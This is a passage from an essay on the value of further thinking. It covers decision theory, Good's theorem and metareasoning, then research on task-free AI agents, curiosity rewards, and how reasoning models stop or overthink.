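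Whether reason requires people to take an interest in a question seems to depend on the question. Suppose an engineer has certified that a bridge is safe, and someone shows her a crack in one of the supports. Even if she no longer cares about the bridge, she should either investigate or withdraw the certificate, because the crack casts doubt on something she has claimed to know. It is much harder to believe that reason requires a passer-by to wonder how many windows the Chrysler Building has. If she never wonders, she hasn't neglected anything she was committed to finding out, and if she counts them, it is probably because she is curious or needs the number for her work.

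## When further thinking is worth its cost

The patient who spent nearly half an hour choosing between two appointment dates should probably have stopped after a minute. Decision theorists have tried to work out what makes another minute of thinking worthwhile, but their standard theory made the question hard even to ask. In 1967 Leonard Savage, who had done much to create that theory, described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Under the theory, she should compute the digit first, even if the computing costs more than the prize, because it follows from things she already knows. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes Savage asking whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

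The usual way to allow for it is to treat thinking as one more action that a person can choose, with a value of its own:

> value of computation = expected value of the best choice after thinking − value of the best choice now − cost of thinking

The expected value is an average over the conclusions the thinker might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

### The carpenter's boards

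Suppose a carpenter can sell some oak boards as they are for £10. A customer will pay £18 if she cuts them into a shelf that fits his alcove, but if the boards are too short, they will be worth nothing once cut. She knows all the measurements but hasn't done the sum, and thinks the shelf is as likely to fit as not.

If she acts now, the shelf is worth £9 on average, so she should sell the boards for £10. If she does the sum first, half the time she will find that the shelf fits and get £18, and half the time she will find that it doesn't and sell the boards for £10, for an average of £14. The sum is therefore worth doing if she values the time and trouble it takes at less than £4.

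She gains from doing the sum only because it might change her mind. If the customer were offering only £8, she would sell the boards whatever the result, so she would gain nothing by doing the sum, though she would learn just as much about the boards. The man with the diary was in a similar position, because his two dates were probably about equally good and even a correct weather forecast could hardly help him.

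Now suppose that the carpenter is indifferent to money, shelves and everything else, so that every outcome is equally good to her. Her best choice after doing the sum is then worth exactly as much as her best choice now, so she gains nothing by doing it. She loses nothing either, since losing an hour matters only to someone who minds losing it. She therefore has no reason to start the sum and, once she has started, no reason to stop. The woman in the chair is in the same position.

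Thinking often comes in steps, each gaining less than the one before. Say the carpenter is planning a staircase and can check her plans for mistakes as often as she likes, at £1.50 a check.

| Check | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £4.00 | £2.50 | £2.50 |
| Second | £2.00 | £0.50 | £3.00 |
| Third | £1.00 | −£0.50 | £2.50 |
| Fourth | £0.50 | −£1.00 | £1.50 |

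She should stop after the second check. If checking were free, every further check would still gain her something, though the gains would never total more than £8. A cost would also give Hume's sceptic a point at which to stop.

### Good's theorem about free evidence

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and everything else you know. Ayer asked why you should base your bet on the second probability if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that you can expect to choose better with more evidence. Frank Ramsey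 had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof compares choosing now with looking first:

1. If you choose now, you have to pick one act to cover every result the observation might have had.
2. If you look first, you can pick the best act for whichever result you get.
3. For each result, the best act for that result is at least as good as the single act you would have picked now.
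4. So, averaged over the results, looking first is at least as good as choosing now.

In symbols, let the *H*s be the ways things might be, the *E*s the possible results of the observation, and *u* the value of act *j* if a given *H* is true. Then:

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, the agent picks an act after each result, and on the right she picks one act in advance. For the carpenter, the left side is 9 + 5 = 14 and the right side is 10. The two sides are equal only if some act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare choosing after the result to setting taxes state by state. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state separately will do at least as well as one that has to impose the same regime on the whole country.

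The theorem has several conditions. The observation must have no drawbacks, which Ahmed and Salow note excludes anything the agent herself considers one, so a film-goer who doesn't want to hear the ending is not a counterexample. Making the observation must not affect whether the agent's acts succeed, as it might if a birdwatcher scared a bird away by creeping closer to identify it. The agent must choose whatever has the highest expected value, revise her probabilities in the standard way, and expect to go on doing both. The possible results must be mutually exclusive, and she must learn exactly which one occurred.

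Ahmed and Salow attack the last condition with the example of a clock that has one hand, sixty positions and no markings. Suppose you can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points at 53, your glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so when the number is odd you will think it is probably even, and vice versa. If someone offers you bets on odd and even that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if you win, you do best not to look, because a glance will lead you to buy the losing bet. The example depends on a disputed view of what people learn from inexact perception, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge, but it shows that the theorem isn't a platitude. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, also rejects the conclusion and examines the presuppositions of the proof. A thinker who couldn't tell exactly what her own reasoning had shown might have a similar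 problem.

If a reasoner meets all the conditions and loses nothing by thinking, having one more relevant thought before she acts is never worse in expectation, and it is better if the thought might change her choice. The same is true after each further thought, so if relevant thoughts never run out, she will never act. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, which only compares acting now with acting after one look, but nothing in the theorem picks out a last thought. If the reasoner considers every outcome equally good, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the theorem gives her no reason to start thinking.

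Good's theorem is about making observations, but the carpenter already has her measurements. Good partly addressed her case. Torsell reports that he treated the evidence a person already has as a kind of record, and consulting that record as an observation. By this argument, if the woman in the chair wanted to get to the coast, she would benefit from consulting her memory of the timetable, provided that this took almost no time or effort.

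Explaining the value of doing the sum requires a change to the standard theory, which assumes that a person gives probability one to everything that follows from what she knows, so she could never learn anything by calculating. Lipman drops this assumption. His agents can treat logically impossible things as possible, and they rule them out by thinking. The carpenter can therefore give even odds to the boards being long enough, although the answer already follows by arithmetic from what she knows.

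### Choosing which thoughts to have

In 1968 Good suggested using the same idea to control a chess program's search. Such a program has to decide both which move to play and which line of play to examine next. The engineer James Matheson had independently noticed that the second decision could be solved with decision theory too. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, computer scientists at Berkeley, set out a general theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about, that developed this idea. In principle, the program should estimate the value of each computation it could perform, carry out the most valuable one, and repeat. When no computation is worth the time it takes, the program should stop and act.

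The value of a computation is hard to estimate properly, because much of it may lie in further computations that it makes possible. Russell and Wefald therefore used a one-step approximation, which values each computation as if it were the last before acting. They admit in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that this assumption is "untenable in general". Even so, their program for the board game Othello examined far fewer positions than a standard search method that evaluated them in the same way, and soundly beat it.

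The approximation can fail when one step of thinking is useful only if another follows. Suppose the carpenter's sum has two halves, each of which costs her £1, and the first half gives her only a subtotal. The subtotal alone won't change her mind, so under the one-step rule the first half gains nothing and she never begins, even though the two halves together cost £2 and gain her £4.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, found that the one-step rule errs in only one direction. Whenever it favours another computation, the best possible policy does too, but it often stops too early because changing one's mind may take more than one computation. Hay and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a reasoner should think. If every computation costs the same, the best policy's expected number of computations is at most

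$$\frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{\text{cost of one computation}}$$

where the value of perfect information is what the reasoner would gain, on average, from learning everything relevant at once. For the carpenter's boards, this is £4. If she did the sum in steps that cost 50p each, the best policy would take no more than eight steps on average. The limit falls to zero when nothing is at stake, and rises without end as the cost of thinking approaches zero.

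Hay and colleagues show that it can be right to spend more effort on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one treatment works half the time. Another works either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and a doctor can run simulated trials of it. A success and a failure cancel out, and if each trial takes little enough effort, she should continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. After fifty successes and fifty failures, she knows exactly as much about the treatment as when she began. If it was worth starting then, it is worth continuing now, because she can't recover the effort she has already spent. She could therefore spend more than the decision was worth, although such long runs are very unlikely and she is practically certain to stop eventually.

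Hay and colleagues also proposed a less short-sighted rule, which allows for any number of further computations but only about one option at a time. In tests with 25 options, this "blinkered" rule did much better than the one-step rule. They then modified a program that plays Go so that it estimated the value of simulating more games before choosing a move. When that value fell below a threshold, the program stopped and saved its unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations available per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the ordinary version. The threshold stood for what the program loses by running another simulation, and Hay and colleagues found a good one by trial. But in this game the loss has a clear source, since a simulation used now can't be used on a harder move later.

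### Deciding how long to decide

All this assumes that the thinker knows what another step of thinking is worth. The carpenter has to estimate how likely she is to change her mind. That takes more thinking, and so does deciding whether the estimate is worth making. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that choosing the best computations is always harder than the problem they are meant to solve, which is why researchers mostly rely on approximations.

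Lipman formalizes the regress. He describes an agent who can take $100 or a prize that depends on whether a very long number is prime, for example $0 if it is and $200 if it isn't. The agent could guess or try to test the number. But he may not know how long the test would take or whether his calculator can handle it, so he could also buy a book of algorithms. He may not know which book to buy either. Each way of resolving his uncertainty brings further uncertainty, which he could also try to resolve.

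Lipman proves that if there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal, these levels eventually stop adding anything new. The agent's list of options then already includes every way he could think about the list. The finite levels aren't enough in general, because a procedure that includes a question about every finite level doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore continues the levels beyond the finite ones, using transfinite ordinals. Only the economist building the model has to go through these levels. The agent just picks the option that looks best to him, whether that is taking the money or buying a book.

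This answers Savage's worry about paradox, because it shows that one can consistently describe people as making the best use of their limited powers of thought. It helps the carpenter less, because the proof doesn't show how to construct the list of options for a real person. Lipman also takes as given the agent's first impressions of how good each option is, which he calls "gut-level". If nothing on the list struck the agent as better than anything else, the agent would have no basis for choosing between more thought and none.

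Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, avoided the calculation. He thought that people usually take the first option they find that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A man who needs a second-hand bicycle might decide that he wants one with working brakes for under £80. He buys the third one he sees, without estimating what he would gain from seeing a fourth. The regress returns if he tries to calculate the best possible standard, but he can start with a rough one, raise it if good bicycles are plentiful, and lower it if they are scarce. Satisficing therefore takes little thought, but it may be a poor strategy when the standard is badly wrong and he has no time to adjust it. It also still depends on preferences, because a bicycle can be good enough only for someone who wants certain things from it.

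Another solution is to do the hard work beforehand. Evolution or experience can give a thinker habits of stopping that work well in the situations it usually meets, so it needn't calculate anything at the time. Engineers can train similar habits into a program. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes an agent with a trained "gating policy", which uses the current situation to select either an immediate reaction or a number of time steps to spend planning. Planning has a drawback here even though nobody has set a penalty for it, because the world keeps changing while the agent plans and it ends up acting in a different situation from the one it started with. A theorem prover's time limit is a much cruder policy fixed in advance, as are some of the limits developers put on language models.

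I find it useful to compare these answers by what each leaves unexplained.

Lipman's proof doesn't explain where first impressions come from, and Simon's rule doesn't explain where the first standard comes from. Learned and evolved habits can account for both. They also end the regress, because a habit operates without anyone first deciding to use it, just as a disposition to infer ends Carroll's regress. But a habit is reliable only in situations like those that formed it. For example, someone who learned to double-check from years of filling in tax returns may waste time double-checking a shopping list. Learning also needs some measure of success.

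### Spiders in a web and clocks in chess

People seem to plan fairly efficiently, at least in simple games. In 2022 the psychologist Frederick Callaway and colleagues published experiments in which people guided a cartoon spider through a web. In the first, 95 participants chose routes of three moves, and each stop added or took away 5 or 10 points. The points were hidden, but participants could click to reveal them, with a three-second delay after each click. The clicks stood for steps of thinking, so the researchers could observe people's planning and compare it with the best possible strategy. That strategy was hard to find because, although the spider had only 17 possible positions, participants might face any of over four billion patterns of revealed points when choosing their next click.

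On average, participants earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. They explored a route that currently looked best 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They were also rightly more likely to stop when the best route was well ahead of the next best, but they responded to this lead less than the best strategy would.

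In another experiment, the researchers varied where the largest gains and losses lay along the routes. People tended to follow one route all the way down when these were at the end, but compared the first stops when they were at the beginning. The one-step approximation predicted people's clicks poorly, so people seem to look more than one step ahead.

These results show that people used their clicks well, but they are weaker evidence about whether people made the right number of clicks. The researchers inferred the cost of a click from each person's behaviour, so someone who stopped early counted as finding clicks costly. Clicking on a web is also easier to observe than thinking, and may work differently.

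Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured the cost separately. They analysed over 12 million online games and used a chess engine to estimate the benefit of thinking in each position. The benefit was how much more likely the player was to win with the best move from a deep search than with the move a very shallow search would select. When it rose from zero to 40 percentage points, players took on average about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games and about two thirds of a second longer in one-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time modestly more.

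Thinking uses up a chess player's time on the clock, and Russek and colleagues measured this loss by how much players' chances of winning fell as their time ran down. Given that loss, the best thinking time rises with the benefit of thinking but gradually levels off, and the players' times had the same pattern. They departed from the best policy in other ways, such as being slowest in the middle of the clock instead of speeding up as their time ran down, perhaps because they had memorised their opening moves. Russek and colleagues don't claim that players consciously weigh the benefit of thinking against the lost time, and a learned habit could produce the same pattern.

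### Are utilities and costs passions?

A follower of Hume can point out that the value of computation combines probabilities with preferences. The carpenter can use reason to estimate how likely the shelf is to fit, but £18 is better than £10 for her only because she wants the money. If every outcome were equally good to her, she would gain nothing by doing the calculation, which corresponds exactly to Hume's premise about indifference.

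How much she loses by thinking longer also depends on what she wants. An hour of thinking is a loss to her because she would rather spend it on something else, just as a chess player's seconds matter because she wants to win. The same preferences can therefore give a person a reason to start thinking and a reason to stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) makes the related point that people and AI models could expect the same improvement in accuracy from another step of reasoning and still value it differently. Knowing how much a step would improve the answer isn't enough to decide whether to take it.

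A rationalist can use the same formula without accepting Hume's view that the values come from desires, because the mathematics doesn't change if they come from what is really good.

The deflationary answer is that utilities are only numbers that describe a pattern of preferences, not passions. As Torsell explains, Savage proved that if a person's preferences are coherent in certain ways, one can assign her probabilities and utilities so that she always prefers the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a similar result. The numbers are partly arbitrary, since utilities of 100, 120 and 136 would represent the carpenter's preferences as well as 0, 10 and 18 do, so a utility of 18 doesn't measure an amount of longing. On this view, one can say that she acts as if she were maximising something without supposing that this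 quantity moves her.

This is a good reason not to equate utilities with felt emotions, and a program that plays Go can have utilities without feeling anything. But the utilities have to represent preferences among outcomes. If a system had no such preferences, all its utilities would be the same and it would gain nothing by thinking. The deflationary answer removes the feeling from Hume's passions but keeps the ranking of outcomes, and a ranking that moves a system is a motivational state.

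An agent can stop at the right point without such a ranking. Suppose the carpenter tells her apprentice to check every plan exactly twice, and he does so out of habit, without caring about mistakes or the time it takes. For the staircase, two checks is the best number. But if the price of timber rises so that each check saves twice as much, the third check becomes worth £2 and still costs £1.50. The carpenter will now check three times, because she wants to avoid expensive mistakes, while the apprentice will still check twice. His rule is enough to make him start and stop, but by that rule two checks are never too few.

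## What starts, directs and stops reasoning in current AI systems

Like the carpenter's apprentice, who starts checking when someone hands him a plan, a language model does nothing until something sets it going. It calculates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation ends when the reply is complete. The model doesn't think about the conversation between its reply and the user's next message, because no calculation takes place in that time.

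### What calls the model

In an AI agent, one message can set off many calls to the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of agent as a language model and software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent why last month's accounts don't balance. The software calls the model with her question, and the model produces a command to open a spreadsheet. The software opens it and calls the model again with the contents. Her one question might lead to forty calls. A timer can also trigger the first call if somebody schedules the question for eight every morning.

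A model's output can start its next round of reasoning, although something else has to make the first call to the model. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes software that has no fixed loop and runs whatever the model writes as a program, which can include a command to call the model again. Models mostly used this to rebuild the usual loop, calling themselves once per turn.

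### Agents without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, September 2025) reported what happened when agents ran continuously without a task. Szeider tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, running each three times for ten cycles. During a cycle, the model could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. What the model wrote at the end of each cycle became its input for the next.

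Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs the agents carried out projects. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find food by following scent trails, invented a "negative pheromone" to mark paths worth avoiding, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four bugs by going through the code in its head, since it had no means of running it.
- In four runs they experimented on themselves. An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Its first action was to read its own notes.
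- In seven runs they philosophised about their own nature. One agent running Claude Opus 4.1 went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems to a theory of consciousness.

The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's two models produced projects, and all three with Opus produced philosophy. Grok 4 produced one run of each kind.

The setup prompted these models to inquire. The software called the model again every time it finished, so a model that wrote "I have nothing to do" would have received that sentence back as its next input. The instructions also described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and added that "you must proactively choose what to explore", so the models' exploring doesn't show that they started on their own initiative. The operator sometimes encouraged exploration too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, he replied that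 the point was to see what an agent would investigate if it were free to.

The instructions didn't mention ants or the Ship of Theseus. The runs are therefore better evidence about how models choose a topic than about what starts them thinking. Szeider thinks the choices probably reflect the models' training.

Agents with shorter instructions did much less. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten models in charge of simulated public offices, such as a hospital planning its staffing and a city dividing up a budget. The files contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. In 1,800 runs, the agents received only an open-ended prompt, such as "Do what you want." They read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they reached the limit on turns or time without writing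 a file. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something.

These agents spent most of their turns looking around, and about a third of those turns rereading files. One model opened the introductory file on its first turn and was reading it again on its fiftieth. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, which it had no way to request. The agents were similar to the patients with auto-activation deficit, except that the patients sat still, while the agents took in a great deal of information without forming a question that it might answer.

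The comparison with Szeider's runs isn't exact, because he examined what the models wrote to themselves, while Kozachek and Srivastava mostly looked for finished work. Claude Sonnet 4, which was in both studies, investigated its own nature in all three of Szeider's runs but produced something in only 32.2% of its open-ended runs in the simulated offices. The longer instructions probably account for some of that difference. Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, so newer ones might do better. More output isn't always better, though. The Swiss model Apertus produced something in 90% of its runs, but in over half of them it wrote only boilerplate.

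### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested a stronger model in an environment with more to do. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes they had set up as pins, and laid out constellations on the ground. Six discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it while jumping, which the island's designers hadn't known.

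Nobody suggested bowling to the agent, but the software began each session with the word "Begin" and sent another prompt whenever the agent stopped. A file describing the agent's character included the sentences "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The agents were told to be curious, but not what to be curious about. Sometimes an agent stopped acting for a while. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, one wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge and answered each of the next few prompts with a single dot. Agents could decline to act, but they couldn't stop the software from prompting them again.

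The *OpenLife* project (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. A scheduled "heartbeat" woke each agent even if nobody had written to it. At first the interval was five minutes, and one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves, which gave each agent some influence over when it would next think.

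Masumori and colleagues classed a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, so a message that followed directly from a heartbeat could also count. Few messages were spontaneous at first. The software they started from described the agent as an assistant with "no independent goals", and spontaneous messages rose steeply after they removed this and called it artificial life instead. They made other changes during the run, so they can't be sure what caused the rise. They concluded that a model good at solving problems people give it is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself going. In the first twelve weeks, one agent earned five dollars by selling a book of its essays, and the researchers had to pay for nearly everything else.

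Developers can also fix in advance how an agent selects its work, and some agent software from 2026 includes a policy for doing so. Suppose a script checks every six minutes whether an agent is idle. If it is, the script sends a prompt to list possible tasks, and a formula scores each from 1 to 10 on four qualities:

> score = 0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × usefulness + 0.2 × novelty

The breadth score is higher for kinds of skill the agent has few of, and the depth score is higher for improvements to skills it often uses. An agent with many skills for web pages and hardly any for spreadsheets might give "learn to merge spreadsheets" scores of 9, 2, 7 and 5, for a weighted total of 6.2. "Make web searches faster" might get 1, 9, 6 and 2, for a weighted total of 4.3. The agent would then start on spreadsheets without anyone having mentioned them, but the developer chose the six minutes,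 the four qualities and their weights.

### Rewarding surprise

Researchers have long tried to build something closer to curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed in the early 1990s that a learning machine could reward itself for encountering things it couldn't yet predict. The basic formula is

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is what the machine predicted it would observe next and $s_{t+1}$ is what it did observe. The reward is the square of the error. Suppose a robot that measures temperature expects 20 degrees in the kitchen and finds 26. Its reward is 36. On its next visit it expects 25, finds 26, and gets a reward of 1. The kitchen soon has nothing more to offer, and the robot does better by trying the cellar.

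In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a reward of this kind to train a program on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The program got no points for making progress, but it learned to cross about 30% of the first level, because new scenery kept appearing as it moved to the right.

The formula fails when something stays unpredictable. If the robot finds a television showing random static, its predictions stay wrong, so the reward never fades and the robot may never leave. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent a remote control that switched to a random channel. The agent took much longer to learn the way to the exit.

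Schmidhuber also proposed one remedy, which is to reward *improvement* in prediction. The robot's errors about the static stay the same size, so it gets no reward for watching it. It also gets no reward in a room it already knows perfectly. This is closer to human curiosity, which in the trivia experiments was strongest when people half knew the answer.

Language models can be trained in a similar way. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them, while a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model gets no reward for inventing a problem that it always solves or never solves, so it gains nothing from inventing impossible problems, which are like the static. For other problems, the reward is the proportion of attempts that fail, so a problem that it solves one time in four earns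 0.75.

Runpeng Dai and colleagues, also in 2025, added one bonus for answers the model had given a low probability and another based on uncertainty about how well it would do. They reported a gain of about three points on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The bonus for improbable answers makes sense only alongside a reward for correct ones, because a model rewarded only for improbability could score very well by writing gibberish.

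The agents on the island needed no such reward while they were there, because their curiosity came from a sentence in a file and from what the model had already learned about how curious people behave. Cloos and colleagues point out that in the older systems an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress. They suggest that research on such signals could help make future models more inclined to play.

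### How a model stops reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. It ends the reasoning by producing a special token, called an end marker, and then writes its answer. At every point, the model gives the end marker some probability of coming next. That probability is tiny after "Let me check that again" and may be high after "So the answer is 12". In the basic design, no separate part of the system judges whether the reasoning has gone on long enough.

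Training shapes these probabilities. Typically, the model writes many chains of reasoning about problems with known answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful chains more likely. This also reinforces the length of those chains. If the reward depends only on a correct answer, another thousand tokens of checking carry no penalty, much as gathering evidence carries none in Good's theorem.

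A length penalty changes this by lowering the reward for longer reasoning. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and every thousand tokens of reasoning subtracts 0.1. A right answer then scores 0.8 after 2,000 tokens and 0.4 after 6,000, so training favours shorter chains. But a right answer that takes 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is lower than the −0.05 for a wrong guess after 500, so training favours guessing on problems that hard.

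A budget limits reasoning from outside the model. When the reasoning reaches, say, 4,000 tokens, the software inserts the end marker and the model has to answer. Software can also prolong reasoning. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait", after which the model carried on and sometimes corrected a mistake. Many commercial models also have an effort setting, which lets the user ask for more or less reasoning without choosing a number of tokens. Szeider, for example, ran o3 at medium effort.

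### Measuring overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it by dividing complete chains of reasoning into steps of about 256 tokens. After each step, they had the model answer sixteen times using only the reasoning up to that point, and recorded how often it was right.

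They then found the earliest point at which accuracy was highest, and defined two measures:

$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens up to that point}}{\text{tokens in the whole chain}}$$

$$\text{accuracy degradation} = \text{accuracy at that point} - \text{accuracy at the end}$$

If a chain of 8,000 tokens reaches its best accuracy of 90% after 3,000 tokens and ends at 80%, its overthinking ratio is 62.5% and its accuracy degradation is 10 percentage points.

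Guan and colleagues tested six models on four groups of problems, with sixteen chains for every problem.

| Problems | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH500 (school mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 |
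| Average | 64.3% | 9.03 |

On average, nearly two thirds of the reasoning came after the best point. Late steps usually left accuracy unchanged, but when they did change it, they lowered it more often than early steps did. The models wasted the most reasoning on MATH500, where they lost the least accuracy.

The best stopping point also varied between chains. When the same model attempted the same problem twice, the two overthinking ratios differed by about 20 percentage points on average. This helps explain why Guan and colleagues found that an ideal rule for stopping each chain could do better than an ideal token limit for each problem. Existing methods fell well short of both ideals.

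The figures for lost accuracy may be too high, because each best point was the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right at every point in a chain, so further reasoning neither helps nor harms. If you test it at thirty points with sixteen answers each, at least one point will usually have twelve right answers by luck. You would record a best accuracy of 75% and a loss of about 25 points by the end. Luck matters less when the model is nearly always right, which might be one reason the measured loss was so small on MATH500.

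### The answer now and the answer later

A second study, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), avoids this problem by choosing the points to test without looking at how the chains end. It distinguishes two probabilities. The *commitment* is the probability that the model's answer would be right if it had to answer now, and the *verdict* is the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy only if the commitment is higher than the verdict.

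Developers sometimes train a program to predict whether a chain of reasoning will end in a right answer. Zhou and colleagues show that this prediction isn't enough to decide when to stop. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending in a right answer if they continue. If the first would be right 75% of the time by answering now and the second only 25% of the time, the first should stop and the second should continue.

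Watching the verdict for signs of decline doesn't help, because an accurate forecast already accounts for the likely effect of further reasoning. A weather forecaster who expects to raise Saturday's chance of rain from 50% to 70% tomorrow should say 70% today. In the same way, an accurate verdict is already low when a loss is predictable, so it doesn't drift down before the loss.

If tokens also cost something, the comparison becomes

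> value of continuing = verdict − commitment − cost of the remaining reasoning

which is the value of computation, applied to the rest of a chain.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how often models abandon a right answer when they keep reasoning. They found 379 chains of reasoning in which a small model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, already had the right answer to a mathematics problem at an early check. They let the model finish its reasoning four times from each of these points. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The model kept the right answer all four times in 348 of the 379 cases, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

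Some earlier reports that long reasoning harms accuracy may have arisen because chains of reasoning with correct answers tend to finish first. Suppose four chains are running and three currently have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains falls from 75% to 50%, though no chain has got worse. Zhou and colleagues followed the same chains over time in six reasoning models. Accuracy among the chains still running generally held steady or rose, by 8.5 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens for the small model and by 20 points for a larger one.

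### Stopping too early

Those improvements are also evidence against stopping at the first plausible answer. Zhou and colleagues tested dozens of stopping rules by replaying chains they had set aside. A rule that stopped when the small model's successive answers agreed cut its tokens by about 42%, but accuracy fell from 77.3% with the full budget to 65.5%. The larger model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.3% under the same kind of rule. Even an ideal rule, given the right answers so that it could stop each chain at the best point, raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the small model and 2.5 for the larger one, though it saved 39% of the tokens.

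In another test, they interrupted the reasoning at 90 points where the small model had the right answer and inserted a sentence announcing a mistake and giving a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the interruption. A model that stops at the first sign of doubt can therefore give a wrong answer that a little more reasoning would have corrected.

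Models can also give up on an idea too soon while continuing to reason. In 2025, Yue Wang and colleagues called this "underthinking" and found that models often began a promising approach to a hard problem, dropped it, and tried several others before giving a wrong answer. A larger reasoning budget might not help such a model, because it doesn't pursue any one approach for long enough.

The two studies of overthinking used different models and problems, so their figures of 9 points and 3.6 don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the reasoning models they tested waste a lot of computation but seldom change a right answer to a wrong one by reasoning further. The problem with overthinking is then mainly the time and electricity it uses, and how much that matters depends on what else someone wants to do with them.

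### Which of these are motives?

Unlike her timer, the cook would have adapted to a hot oven. We can test an AI system the same way, by changing the circumstances so that its usual behaviour no longer leads to the usual result and checking whether it does something else to get that result.

The calling software applies control rules and fails this test. A heartbeat woke an OpenLife agent every five minutes through the night, even though the agent had nothing to do. A token budget inserts the end marker at 4,000 tokens, even if the model is one line from the solution.

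A length penalty ranks outcomes during training, since a short right answer gets a higher reward than a long one. After training, the model has a learned tendency to produce the end marker at certain points. If electricity became free overnight, the model wouldn't start reasoning for longer unless someone changed a setting or mentioned it in the prompt. Curiosity rewards also rank outcomes, and a program that is still learning from one changes its behaviour whenever it finds a better source of surprise. This is why such a program can get stuck in front of a television that keeps showing unpredictable images. During training, the reward and the learning process together work much like a motivational state.

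The best case for a motivational state in a running system comes from what agents do once they have a goal. One of the agents on the island tried to reach its highest point, the Spire, and failed. An hour later it discovered that it could put down a rock and stand on it, so it carried the rock up a hill, jumped from it and fell short. It then went back for a cube, threw it on top of the rock, added another, and reached the Spire from the top. Another agent recorded fifty successful juggling catches, then noticed that the cubes had barely left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Unlike a timer, these agents treated some outcomes as better than others and changed their methods to get them, which is what the definition of a motivational state requires.

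It is less clear where such a state is. The island software wiped the agent's working text every hour, so a goal survived only if the agent had written it in a notes file. Perhaps the goal belongs to the model and its notes together, as a forgetful person's plans may depend on a diary.

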